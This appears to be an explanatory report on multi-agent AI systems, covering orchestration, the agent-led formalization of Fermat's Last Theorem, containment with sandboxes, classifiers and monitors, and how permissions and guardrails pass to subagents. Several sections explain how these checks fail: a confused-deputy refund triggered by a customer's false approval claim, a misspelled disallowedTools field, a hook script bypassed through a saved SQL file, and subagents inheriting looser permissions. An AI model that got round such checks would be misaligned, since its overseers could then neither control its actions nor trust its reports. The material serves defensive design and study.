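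The lead agent chooses each subagent's question, but Anthropic's developers wrote the standing prompt that explains how to research it. It tells each subagent to review what it has found and what is still missing, decide which tool and search would help most, run that search, and repeat the cycle.

Tool descriptions also matter, because a subagent can do badly on a well-written task if it misunderstands its search tool. Anthropic built an agent that tried a flawed tool dozens of times and then rewrote the tool's description. Later agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time.

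### Fifty subagents for a simple question

Early versions of the system had trouble judging how much work a question needed. The lead agent sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query. Agents also searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, kept working after they had enough results, and distracted one another with too many updates.

Anthropic addressed these problems mainly by changing the prompts. In one published version, it instructs the lead agent to do any quick planning or initial research itself, then start several subagents in parallel, typically three, and leave the longer searches to them. The instruction makes an exception for straightforward questions.

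A prompt can make a lead agent much less likely to start 50 subagents, but it can't guarantee that the agent won't. A limit in the runtime can, but a strict limit is a drawback for questions that divide naturally into 50 parts.

### What the 2025 evaluation measured

Anthropic tested a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents. On an internal test of research questions, the team outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This gain is relative, so it could mean a rise from 20 points to 38 or from 50 to 95. Anthropic has since replaced both models, so the result may not apply to newer ones.

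In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic concluded that a multi-agent system is worth its expense only when the answer is valuable enough, and that it works best for questions with many independent directions to pursue.

These figures don't isolate the effect of having a lead agent. The team also had several contexts, searched in parallel and, if its usage was typical, consumed far more tokens than the single agent. Any of these could raise the score even if the lead agent didn't assign tasks well.

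Another result suggests that token use matters a great deal. On BrowseComp, a test in which agents look for obscure facts on the web, it explained 80% of the variance in performance. ZenML, a company that makes software for running AI systems, puts this figure in the same sentence as the 90.2% gain, but the two come from different tests. The 80% is also a correlation, so it doesn't mean that four-fifths of the team's advantage came from using more tokens, or that a single agent would catch up if it kept searching.

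Two further comparisons would help separate these causes. In the first, a single agent would get as many tokens as the whole team, which would test whether dividing the work helps. In the second, a fixed program would split each question among the subagents and merge their findings. If the program did as well as the lead agent, the gain would come from parallel searching and not from the lead agent's judgment.

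Anthropic's figure for speed has a similar problem, because it combines the effects of two changes. Anthropic had the lead agent start its subagents in parallel, and had each subagent use at least three tools in parallel. Together, these changes cut research time for complex questions by up to 90%.

### The first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language like Lean so that a computer can check every step. Mathematicians skip steps that readers will find obvious, but a Lean proof must include them, so it is far longer. A community project led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London began formalizing a proof of the theorem in 2024, and its members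 expected the work to take years.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of Claude agents completed a formal proof in 11 days, from August 7 to 17. They generated about six billion tokens. The result had 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics.

In several earlier failed attempts, the agents made some progress but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab, a Columbia University lab, adds that they lost track of which theorems depended on which and repeated one another's work. These attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, not counting boilerplate, so the agents could evidently prove theorems but needed a better way to divide them up.

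The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform for formalizing mathematics. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher who also has a group at Columbia, had designed the platform with colleagues there.

### How Prove2Me divides the work

The main idea of the *Prove2Me* platform (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is to store each theorem's statement separately from its proof. Once an agent posts a statement, nobody can change it. Any agent can then submit a proof, which the platform accepts if it compiles, proves exactly the posted statement, and contains no unproved placeholders or new axioms. An agent can also submit a proof that the statement is false.

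An agent that can't prove a hard theorem directly can prove it on the assumption that some smaller statements are true. Those statements then become new tasks for anyone to take. Suppose theorem A follows from B and C, and C follows from D. One agent can show that B and C imply A while a second works on B, a third derives C from D and a fourth works on D. None of them has to wait, because each needs only the other statements, not their proofs. When the last proof arrives, the platform marks C and then A as proved.

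The statements and their links form a directed acyclic graph, a network of dependencies with no loops, so a theorem can never end up supporting itself. DAPLab (2026) calls a project of this kind a "mission", which people and agents can work on in parallel. An agent looking for work queries the graph for unproved statements that are ready. Software lists the options and the agent that will do the work can pick one, whereas in LangGraph's `create_supervisor` a supervisor's model would make that choice.

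Separate files also avoid the problems of having many agents edit the same files, where changes interfere with each other and Lean has to recompile everything that depends on a changed part. Many teams handle these problems with the version control system Git, in which each contributor edits a separate branch and then asks to merge it into the main one. According to Chen and colleagues, large teams of agents that work this way end up waiting in a single merge queue. On Prove2Me, an agent can add a proof without merging it into anyone else's file.

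Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. The statement might leave out a condition or be true for a trivial reason. Prove2Me therefore has a person review the core of each mission: the main theorem, the definitions and the most important intermediate results. An agent that hasn't seen the original text translates the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics, and the person compares the translation with the original. Agents can add other intermediate statements without review because Lean will reject any invalid proof of the main theorem.

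According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people on the project wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the final theorem. The agents wrote the intermediate statements and usually checked one another's before anyone started a proof. A false intermediate statement couldn't have produced a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the team could have wasted days trying to prove it. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma, but before anyone tried to prove it, another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had only reasoned about.

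### Who was in charge of the first proof

Anthropic's accounts differ in emphasis. In September, the company wrote that Claude had worked largely autonomously, with only occasional instructions from Peng, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". In November, it wrote that the agents had relied on direction from a researcher. Both descriptions can be accurate, since Peng told the agents which parts of the proof to prioritize, and the agents decided how to split those parts, which statements to prove and how to prove them.

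The agents also kept a shared plan, which often greatly overestimated how long each part would take. On the morning of the fifth day, the estimate for the rest of the proof of a major theorem by Barry Mazur was still "1–3 weeks". The agents finished it that evening. On the tenth day, one agent gave another a problem that the first expected to take weeks. The second solved it in just over two hours, mostly because one of its own earlier proofs already contained the hard part. An orchestrator that assigned agents by these estimates would have sent many of them to problems that were nearly solved.

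Anthropic's September article doesn't give the exact number of agents or say whether one led the others. It mentions a harness, or runtime, based on Claude Code, the company's coding agent, but doesn't explain how the harness assigned work. The longer timeline includes excerpts in which agents review statements, object to mistakes and hand over tasks, but Claude chose most of these excerpts, so they don't show who usually assigned work to whom.

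No agent had the authority to declare the theorem proved. The platform marked it as proved at 10 p.m. on the eleventh day, after the last open statement closed. About 25 minutes later, an agent told the team that the platform had checked each theorem individually and that an independent check of the whole proof was still pending. That check recompiled the whole proof outside the platform, and another program confirmed that the final statement matched the version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Mathlib.

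### One lead agent and 999 helpers

Anthropic then tried a team with a formal hierarchy. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me and without a researcher steering them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) rounds the time to 30 hours.

The team used a third as many output tokens as the Prove2Me project and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. The token and line counts in the last column are calculated from those fractions.

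| | Prove2Me project | 1,000-agent project |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | One lead agent and 999 helpers |
| Model | A research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | An early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Direction from a researcher | Occasional priorities | None during the run |
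| Where agents found work | Prove2Me's graph | A shared database and the lead agent's assignments |

Much of the high-level planning was complete before the lead agent began. Anthropic gave the 1,000 agents 60 statements to prove, each with a one-line description. These were the final theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. The agents also received the definitions they needed, a one-sentence outline of the classical route to the proof, and 47 lemmas that the Prove2Me project had already proved.

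Each agent had a shell, a file editor, and a copy of Lean and Mathlib. It also had its own Git branch and could ask to merge finished work into the main branch, where a grader checked the proofs. These are general tools, whereas Prove2Me is designed for mathematics.

Anthropic first ran its agents on a single shared machine, which reached its limits at about 100 agents. More than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. For the larger team, Anthropic gave each agent its own lightweight virtual machine. The agents then needed somewhere to share information, so Anthropic added a Postgres database that they could all reach from their shells.

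Anthropic told the lead agent to split up the problem and assign the parts to the helpers, and told the helpers to expect tasks from the lead agent and to ask it about any that were unclear. During the run, the harness sent the lead agent 19 reminders, about one every hour and a half, that gave the remaining time and encouraged it to continue. Anthropic gave the team no other advice on how to organize itself or prove the theorem.

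### What the lead agent still decided

In principle, the lead agent made two important decisions: how to divide the 60 statements into smaller tasks, and which helpers should work on them. In other ways, it had less freedom than the lead agent in the Research system. Anthropic fixed the number of helpers at 999, and the lead agent didn't choose the goal or the milestones. Its opinion of a proof counted for little, because Lean and the grader determined whether the proof was correct.

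The helpers used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. Suppose the database lists each task with the name of the agent working on it, and two helpers try to claim the same free task at the same moment. The database can handle each claim as a transaction, an operation that either succeeds completely or has no effect. The first helper's name is recorded, the second helper's claim fails, and that helper looks for another task. The lead agent doesn't have to be involved.

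Martin's description of the harness includes both the instruction to assign work and the practice of claiming it, but doesn't explain how they fitted together. This could work in at least two ways. The lead agent might name a helper for each task, and the helper would claim it only to confirm that it had started. Or the lead agent might post a long list of tasks and let the helpers choose, in which case the helpers would make most of the routing decisions.

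The lead agent probably didn't manage every helper individually, because even at one minute per task, writing the first round of assignments would have taken more than 16 hours. It could have used its shell to run a script that assigned tasks in bulk, but a script can't give each helper the kind of careful description that the Research system's subagents need.

Reading the results would have been just as hard. If each helper had returned a 1,000-token report, a single round would have produced about a million tokens, five times the context limit that Anthropic described for its Research system in 2025. With a database, the lead agent can look up how many tasks are still open, or read the notes on one milestone, without loading the other records.

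Like the saved plan in Research, the database preserves information that no agent currently has in its context, but it does so for the whole team rather than just the lead agent. Helpers can also learn directly from one another. If one discovers that an approach fails, it can write a note that the others find before they try the same thing. A mistaken note could mislead many helpers. Lean will reject a false claim about a lemma, but a research report has no comparable check.

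This project combined two designs that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code treats separately. In one, subagents report to a main agent. In the other, the members of an "agent team" share a task list, claim work and message one another. Anthropic recommends a single agent or subagents for work with many dependencies, because teams add coordination overhead. A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has an enormous number of dependencies, but agents can work on a lemma and the results that depend on it at the same time if the lemma is stated precisely, whereas most jobs can't be divided so cleanly.

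It is less clear how the team avoided the merge queue that Chen and colleagues had warned about, since all 1,000 agents submitted their proofs to one main branch. The shorter proof would have helped, as would having only 60 required statements. The helpers may also have combined their work before submitting it.

### Whether the hierarchy made the proof faster

The 1,000-agent project finished about nine times sooner than the Prove2Me project, but the lead agent may have had little to do with that. Its team also had a newer model, many more agents, a list of milestones and 47 finished lemmas. The agents didn't necessarily get more done per hour, either. A thousand agents running for 28.7 hours used 28,700 agent-hours, while the Prove2Me project used about 13,000 if "dozens" meant 50.

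The lower token count is more impressive, because adding agents normally increases it. But the milestones and lemmas spared the team some of the work that the Prove2Me project had to do, and a better model may also find shorter proofs. Measuring the lead agent's contribution would require running the same 1,000 agents with the same database and starting material, but without assigning a lead.

Martin calls the project a toy experiment and concludes only that such teams can complete ambitious jobs within carefully designed safety limits. The project shows that a team of this size no longer needs a platform built specially for mathematics. It is not evidence that the team needs a lead agent, although Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents still struggle when working as peers without a clear hierarchy.

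### How Anthropic contained the 1,000 agents

Anthropic put several safeguards around the team, on the principle that no single one is enough:

- **Sandboxes.** Each agent worked in an isolated environment with no internet access.
- **A gateway.** The only connection out of a sandbox led to a program that called the Claude models and passed requests to the Git repository and the database.
- **A classifier.** An automatic check examined every shell command and file edit before it ran.
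- **An offline monitor.** A separate system reviewed each of the team's actions, but not in real time.

The classifier checks a command before it runs, so it can prevent harm, but it has to decide quickly, and a command that looks harmless alone may be part of a harmful plan. The monitor can consider more of the record, but it reviews the action after it has happened. The sandbox limits the damage in the meantime.

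None of these safeguards depended on the lead agent. The lead agent couldn't give a helper internet access by assigning a task that required it, and the classifier checked its own commands too. Anthropic set these permissions in the surrounding software, so a mistaken or badly behaved lead agent couldn't have removed them. Anthropic's September article on the Prove2Me project doesn't describe comparable safeguards, so readers can't compare how securely the two teams ran from these accounts.

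The sandboxes separated the agents from the internet but not from one another. All 1,000 used the same database, and a helper could leave a note there that changed what other helpers did next. The lead agent would not see the note unless it happened to look it up.

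## Do permissions belong to the orchestrator, the workers or the surrounding software?

Permissions belong to the surrounding software. A model can only request an action, and the runtime determines whether to carry it out. That is why the lead agent in Anthropic's 1,000-agent project could assign tasks but couldn't give a helper internet access.

An orchestrator that lacks the tool for an action can still cause that action by delegating to a worker that has the tool. Whether this is safe depends on what the runtime checks when the worker calls the tool.

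### Four kinds of control

The model's provider usually doesn't execute the tools. OpenAI's *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026), a guide to building an assistant for an investment firm, explains that the model names a tool and its parameters, and the application's code runs the tool. One sample tool, meant to search a database of possible deals, returns made-up results, and a comment marks where a developer would connect the real database.

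The online shop has four ways to limit refunds:

| Control | Example | Can the model disregard it? | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a prompt | "Never refund a pending charge" | Yes | The model overlooks the rule or believes a message that contradicts it |
| Tool list | The delivery agent has no refund tool | No | The agent has another tool that can do the same thing, or asks an agent that has the refund tool |
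| Credentials | The billing lookup uses an account that can only read charges | No | The developer gives the account more access than it needs |
| Human approval | An employee must approve each refund | No | The employee approves a bad request |

An instruction works only if the model follows it. In LangChain's GDP example, the research agent reported a percentage despite an instruction not to do any math. With the other three controls, the model can request a forbidden action, but the runtime or the payment service won't carry it out.

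A tool list gives much less protection when it includes a general tool. For instance, a shell runs any command an agent writes, so an agent with a shell can usually change files even if the developer has removed its file editor.

### Tools and credentials in the four frameworks

LangGraph, AutoGen, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK all let developers give each agent its own tools, but in each of them an agent can get at tools outside its own list:

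| Framework | Where the developer assigns tools | How an agent can reach other tools |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | On each worker; the supervisor has a tool for each worker | The supervisor calls a worker that has them |
| AutoGen | On each agent | In the original version, one agent can propose a function call that another executes |
| CrewAI | On an agent or a task | The manager delegates to a coworker that has them |
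| OpenAI Agents SDK | On each agent, along with its handoffs | The agent hands off to, or calls, an agent that has them |

Some frameworks give workers broader access to tools by default. In LangChain's Deep Agents, the general-purpose worker has all the main agent's tools, and in OpenAI's newer multi-agent feature, every subagent has all the tools in the request.

For hierarchical crews, CrewAI recommends assigning tools to agents, and suggests assigning them to tasks when developers want precise control over when a tool is available. That control may be less precise than it sounds, because CrewAI creates a temporary task from the manager's text when the manager delegates. A shop that attached its refund tool to the original task should therefore test which agent receives it.

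A tool connects to outside services with whatever credentials the developer supplied, regardless of these settings. Suppose the shop's billing and refund functions both use a key with full access to the payment service. The billing agent can't issue refunds, but only because its function contains no code for doing so. If a developer later replaced that function with one that accepts any payment command, the billing agent could issue refunds too. If the new function used a read-only key, the payment service would reject those refunds.

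Agents that share a function also share its credentials, unless the code selects different credentials for each agent. To give two agents different access to the same service, the shop needs two keys as well as two tool lists.

### How an orchestrator can cause a refund without the refund tool

Suppose the shop's manager agent can call the refund agent but has no refund tool. A customer writes, "You charged me twice, and your colleague has already approved my refund for charge 1042." The manager skips the billing check and sends the refund agent the task "Refund $60 for charge 1042, already approved". Nothing in the task shows that the approval is unverified, so the refund agent calls its tool. The shop pays out $60 without checking the charge, even though no agent used a tool outside its own list.

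Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its permission on behalf of another program that lacks it. Handoffs allow the same thing. In sample code for the Agents SDK, OpenAI gives a triage agent direct handoffs to a billing agent and a refund agent, so a customer can reach the refund agent without a billing check.

If the shop removed the refund agent from the manager's list, it would block legitimate refunds too. It could instruct the refund agent to verify every claim, but the agent's model might not do it. A more reliable solution is to put the check in the refund tool's code:

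1. Take the customer's account number from the application, so that the model can't supply someone else's.
2. Look up the charge and confirm that it belongs to that account.
3. Confirm that the order has another charge for the same amount, and that both have settled.
4. Confirm that the shop hasn't already refunded either charge.
5. Pay the amount in the record, whatever amount the model asked for.

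Charge 1042 is pending, so the request fails at step 3. It would fail there even if the manager had skipped the billing check or the billing agent had left "pending" out of its report. Unlike the routing rules in AutoGen and the Agents SDK, the check at step 3 also limits how much the refund agent can pay.

The tool also has to perform steps 4 and 5 as one operation. Otherwise, if two agents requested the same refund at nearly the same moment, both requests could pass the check before either payment appeared in the records.

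These rules cover only duplicate charges. Refunds for damaged parcels take more judgment, so the shop could send those requests to an employee.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* likewise recommends putting the check next to the tool that causes the effect. OpenAI gives stricter advice for cybersecurity agents, which may run real attacks on systems they have permission to test. Before each sensitive call, the application should compare the target, action and caller's identity with the written scope of the job. It should block the call if the reviewer doesn't respond in time. The shop could apply the same rule when its payment records are unavailable.

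### Which agents a guardrail covers

According to OpenAI, the Agents SDK runs input guardrails only for the first agent in the chain and output guardrails only for the agent that gives the final answer, so an agent can work without its own input or output guardrails running. Tool guardrails run on the function tools the developer has attached them to.

Consider the handoff run in which the conversation goes from triage to billing, then to refund and finally to delivery:

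| Guardrail | Attached to | Does it run? |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Triage agent | Yes, on the customer's message |
| Input | Refund agent | No, because the run started with the triage agent |
| Output | Refund agent | No, because the delivery agent writes the reply |
| Output | Delivery agent | Yes, but after any refund |
| Tool | Refund tool | Yes, whenever an agent calls the tool |

An input guardrail on the refund agent does nothing in this run, although it appears to protect refunds. The output guardrail on the delivery agent can stop a reply that promises the wrong amount, but it can't recover money the shop has already paid. Only the tool guardrail checks the payment before it happens. If the shop later adds a second tool that pays out store credit, it has to attach the guardrail to that tool too.

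Guardrail coverage can also change between messages. If the application sends the customer's next message straight to the last active agent, the triage agent's input guardrail doesn't run. The shop should therefore attach the same guardrail to every agent that can start a run.

Developers can have an input guardrail finish before the agent starts, or run both in parallel to save time. In parallel mode, the agent might call a tool before the guardrail stops the run, so it is better to let the guardrail finish first when the agent can spend money.

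A guardrail can also use its own model. In OpenAI's example, a small agent reads each message to a support agent and decides whether it asks for help with math homework. If it does, the SDK raises an error and the support agent never starts. The code enforces this decision strictly, but the decision may be wrong because a model makes it.

### Pausing for a person's approval

To require approval in the Agents SDK, the developer marks the tool itself. The model can still call the tool, but the runtime doesn't execute the call immediately. For a refund, the process goes like this:

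1. The refund agent's model calls the refund tool, and the runtime records an interruption.
2. The run returns to the shop's application with a list of pending calls and a saved state.
3. The application shows the call to an employee and records the decision.
4. The application resumes the same run from the saved state.

The process is the same whether the refund agent received the conversation through a handoff or is working as a tool inside a manager's run. In the second case, the interruption goes to the application rather than to the manager's model, so the model can't interpret or approve it. The manager can't write its reply until someone decides, and if it hasn't asked for the delivery date yet, the customer has to wait for that too. The application can store the state and resume hours later.

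The developer still has to build the step where a person reviews each request. OpenAI's sample code prints the name of each pending tool and then approves every call automatically. This is fine for demonstrating the pause, but if a shop copied it, no employee would review the calls. The sample also doesn't print the tool's parameters, so somebody who sees only "Approval required: cancel_order" can't tell which order the agent wants to cancel. For refunds, the shop should show the employee the charge record next to the request, since the request alone wouldn't indicate that charge 1042 is pending.

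### What subagents inherit in Claude Code

Coding agents show how these controls work together, because they can edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. In Claude Code, the user talks to a main agent, which can start subagents.

Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that a subagent inherits the main conversation's tools by default, with some exceptions. For example, a subagent normally can't use the tool for asking the user a question. Subagents usually run in the background, where they have fewer built-in tools but keep all the tools from MCP servers. The developer can narrow the list further with a `tools` or `disallowedTools` field in the file that defines the subagent.

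A spelling mistake can undo this restriction. Claude Code ignores any field name it doesn't recognise and doesn't report an error during the session. If a developer misspells `disallowedTools`, the subagent starts with the tools the developer meant to remove.

A subagent can also have access that the main agent lacks. A developer can connect an MCP server to only one subagent, which keeps the server's tools out of the main conversation. If the shop connected its payment service this way, the main agent would have no payment tool but could still delegate payments to the subagent.

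Permission modes determine which calls need approval. The table combines the descriptions in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* with the rules for subagents:

| Mode of the main conversation | What generally runs without asking the user | Mode of a subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading | Its own setting, if it has one |
| `acceptEdits` | Reading, file edits and common file commands | `acceptEdits` |
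| `plan` | Reading, and sometimes commands that a classifier approves | `plan` |
| `auto` | Everything, with a classifier checking for harmful actions | `auto` |
| `dontAsk` | Only tools the user has approved in advance | Its own setting, if it has one |
| `bypassPermissions` | Nearly everything | `bypassPermissions` |

A subagent can therefore have looser rules than the main conversation. If the user works in Manual mode and the subagent's file specifies `acceptEdits`, the subagent can edit files without asking. Claude Code makes an exception for `bypassPermissions`, which a subagent can use only if the main conversation does.

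Conversely, a stricter setting for a subagent may have no effect. If a developer sets a subagent to Manual mode so that it asks before every edit, Claude Code ignores the setting when the main conversation is in `auto`. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, `auto` is now the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, while Enterprise customers and developers who use the API have to choose it.

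In `auto` mode, a second model, the classifier, replaces the user's approval for most actions. It applies the main conversation's rules to a subagent's tool calls, and it reviews the subagent's work and final report before the main agent receives the report.

Deny rules are stricter because they block a tool or command in every mode, including `bypassPermissions`, for both the main agent and subagents. A deny rule is the right way to stop every agent from running `git push`, which uploads code to a shared repository. Listing that command under a subagent's `disallowedTools` would instead remove the subagent's access to the whole shell.

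### Who can start subagents and approve their requests

A Claude Code subagent can start its own subagents, up to three layers below the main conversation. By default, the main agent and its subagents can't start another subagent while 20 are running, but there is no limit on the total over a session. The user can change both the depth limit and the limit of 20.

The ability to start a subagent is itself a permission, because the new subagent may have more tools than the agent that started it. Anthropic advises developers to withhold the `Agent` tool from a reviewer that should stay read-only. Otherwise, the reviewer could presumably ask a general-purpose subagent to edit files. Developers can list which types of subagent the main agent may start, but the same list in a subagent's file doesn't restrict which types that subagent can start.

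When a background subagent needs approval, the request appears in the user's main session with the subagent's name. The user can approve the call, or deny it and let the subagent continue. Permission granted for the rest of the session covers the whole session, including the main agent, so a user who wants to allow a command for only one subagent can approve just that call.

The main agent can't approve anything on the user's behalf. It can give a subagent new instructions, but no message from any agent counts as approval or changes a subagent's permission settings. If a subagent tells the main agent that the user has approved deleting a file, Claude Code delivers the message under a header stating that such claims carry no authority from the user. The main agent might still try to delete the file, but its tool call has to pass the usual permission checks.

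### A database reader with a shell

One of Anthropic's examples combines an instruction with an enforced check. The subagent `db-reader` answers questions about a database. Its prompt tells it to run only `SELECT` queries, which read data, and to refuse requests to change data. But its only tool is a shell, which can run any database command.

Anthropic therefore adds a hook, a script that Claude Code runs before each shell command, whether or not the subagent's model follows its prompt. The script searches the command for words such as `INSERT`, `UPDATE` and `DELETE`. If it finds one, Claude Code blocks the command and shows the subagent an error.

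The hook only checks the text of the command, though. Anthropic gives two versions of the script, and the shorter one doesn't check for `REPLACE`, which overwrites rows in some databases. Both versions would allow a command that runs a saved file called `cleanup.sql`, even if the file deleted every customer record. They would also block a harmless search for log entries that contain the word "delete".

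If the subagent's file belongs to a project, Claude Code skips the hooks in that file until the user marks its folder as trusted. The subagent still runs, with only the prompt and the session's ordinary permission checks to limit it. On macOS and Linux, the developer also has to make the hook's script executable, or it fails without blocking anything.

A read-only database account would be more reliable than either version of the script. The database would reject every change, however the subagent wrote the command and whether or not the hook ran. The account should be the only one the subagent can reach, because a shell might let it find other passwords stored on the computer.

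### What subagents inherit in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system limits what a local Codex agent can touch, typically to the current project folder, and network access is off by default. An approval policy determines when Codex has to stop and ask. A deceptive task message can't widen the sandbox, but a user can choose a wider one.

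Codex subagents inherit the current sandbox policy. A developer can make a subagent read-only in its configuration file, as OpenAI does for a code reviewer in one example. But OpenAI says that when Codex starts a subagent, it reapplies any permission choices the user has made during the session, even if the subagent's file sets a different default. If the user has switched to a mode with more access, the reviewer may be able to write files. Developers who depend on the read-only setting should test it after changing permissions in a session.

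Codex and Claude Code handle delegation and approvals somewhat differently:

| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| What a subagent inherits | Most tools, and usually the permission mode | The sandbox policy, approval choices and, unless its file changes them, MCP servers |
| Can it start further subagents? | Yes, up to three layers by default | Unclear in the current documentation |
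| Where approval requests appear | In the main session, with the subagent's name | In the command-line version, over the current view, with the name of the source thread |

It is unclear whether subagents can start their own subagents, because OpenAI changed the list of settings. In an older version of the documentation, OpenAI described a depth limit that let the main agent start subagents but stopped those from starting more. It warned that raising the limit could lead to repeated delegation and higher costs. The current list has a limit on how many subagents can be open at once but none on depth, so the old limit may no longer apply.

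In the command-line version of Codex, the user can open the subagent's thread before answering its request, which helps when the command is hard to understand without seeing the earlier work. If Codex can't show the request to anyone, for example in an automated overnight run, the action fails and the main agent's workflow receives the error.

ChatGPT Work runs subagents on OpenAI's servers and doesn't offer these local sandbox and approval settings. Its subagents use the tools available to the parent chat, and permissions for websites and connected services vary by tool. A user who wants to keep subagents away from a service should therefore restrict the parent chat's access before asking it to delegate.

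An organisation can also limit which permissions users may choose. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own setup, which permits only two sandboxes, one that is read-only and one that can write to the workspace. A subagent therefore shouldn't be able to inherit unrestricted access, because no user can select it for the main session. OpenAI also allows connections to expected websites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

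That setup uses `auto_review` for approvals, an automatic reviewer that lets routine work continue and stops riskier actions. Applications built with the Agents SDK don't get this reviewer by default, so the shop would have to add its own.

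## Does central orchestration improve results, and at what cost?

Central orchestration helps with some tasks and hurts with others, and it usually costs more than a single agent. In one large comparison, teams with an orchestrator succeeded on 63% of financial research questions, against 35% for single agents. In a planning game, the same kind of team succeeded half as often as a single agent. The effect depends largely on whether agents can work on parts of the task separately.

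### Counting model calls

LangChain compares the cost of its designs by counting model calls. In its simplest example, the user writes "Buy coffee", and only a coffee agent has the tool for buying it. The calls would go like this:

| Call | Subagents | Handoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The main agent calls the coffee agent | The first agent hands the conversation to the coffee agent |
| 2 | The coffee agent calls the purchase tool | The coffee agent calls the purchase tool |
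| 3 | The coffee agent reports to the main agent | The coffee agent answers the user |
| 4 | The main agent answers the user | |

Central control adds the fourth call because the result has to go back through the main agent. If the user then asks for another coffee, the handoff design needs only two more calls because the coffee agent is still handling the conversation. The subagent design needs four more because the main agent has to delegate again. Over both requests, handoffs take 5 calls and subagents take 8.

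Central control takes fewer calls and tokens than handoffs when the user asks for a comparison of Python, JavaScript and Rust, and each language has its own agent with about 2,000 tokens of documentation. The main agent calls all three in one turn, each answers in one call, and the main agent combines the answers, for a total of 5 calls and about 9,000 tokens. With handoffs, the agents have to take turns. LangChain puts this at 7 or more calls, which would fit one call by the first agent and two by each language agent, one to do the work and one to pass on the conversation or answer. The total rises to at least 14,000 tokens because each agent also rereads what the earlier ones wrote.

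These counts are illustrative and assume that every run goes to plan. They don't measure how often real agents repeat a step or whether their answers are correct.

LangChain also overstates how many tokens subagents save compared with a third design, in which a single agent loads "skills" (instructions and documentation) when it needs them. For the language question, the single agent makes only 3 calls but processes 15,000 tokens, because it rereads all 6,000 tokens of documentation after loading them. Subagents process 9,000 tokens, which is 40% fewer, but LangChain gives the overall saving as 67%. That figure would be right for the documentation in a single call, where a subagent reads 2,000 tokens and the single agent reads 6,000.

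### One agent against four kinds of team

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared designs on the same tasks, testing 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every structure had the same tools and prompts, and the agents in a team shared the same total number of steps that a single agent got.

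The teams came in four kinds. In a centralized team, an orchestrator assigned work over several rounds and checked the results. In a decentralized team, peers debated until they agreed. Members of an independent team never communicated, and the software simply joined their outputs. A hybrid team had an orchestrator but also let its workers message one another.

The table shows average success rates on five of the six benchmarks:

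| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Research for a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many websites | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Workbench | Office jobs with 16 tools | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

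The sixth benchmark, Terminal-Bench, tests agents on technical tasks done from a command line. Single agents scored 34.4%, centralized teams 27.8% and independent teams 35.0%. Across all six benchmarks, the simple average was 45.5% for single agents and 44.0% for centralized teams, so adding an orchestrator and workers didn't raise scores overall.

Even on Finance Agent, most of the gain comes from parallel work alone. Independent teams scored about 55% there, a 57% relative improvement over single agents, and central coordination added about eight percentage points.

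The small differences in the table may be chance. Each combination on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench covered only 20 tasks, and a single result was typically uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. The differences on Finance Agent and PlanCraft are too large to dismiss as chance, and they rest on 50 to 100 tasks per combination.

Centralized teams were also less efficient than single agents, averaging 27.7 turns per task compared with 7.2 and achieving about a third as many successes per token. Kim and colleagues say they matched all the systems at about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. This is consistent with the efficiency figures only if those figures include other tokens, such as messages between agents, in which case the teams used more tokens than "matched" suggests.

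### What the orchestrator's checks achieved

The orchestrator's clearest benefit was catching some of its workers' errors. Kim and colleagues found that single agents failed to use information they already had at rates between 15.8% and 25.2%. In centralized teams the rate was 8.3%, and contradictions and calculation errors were also less common. Independent teams, whose work nobody checked, showed no such improvement. Hybrid teams had the most coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at 12.4% compared with 1.8% for centralized teams.

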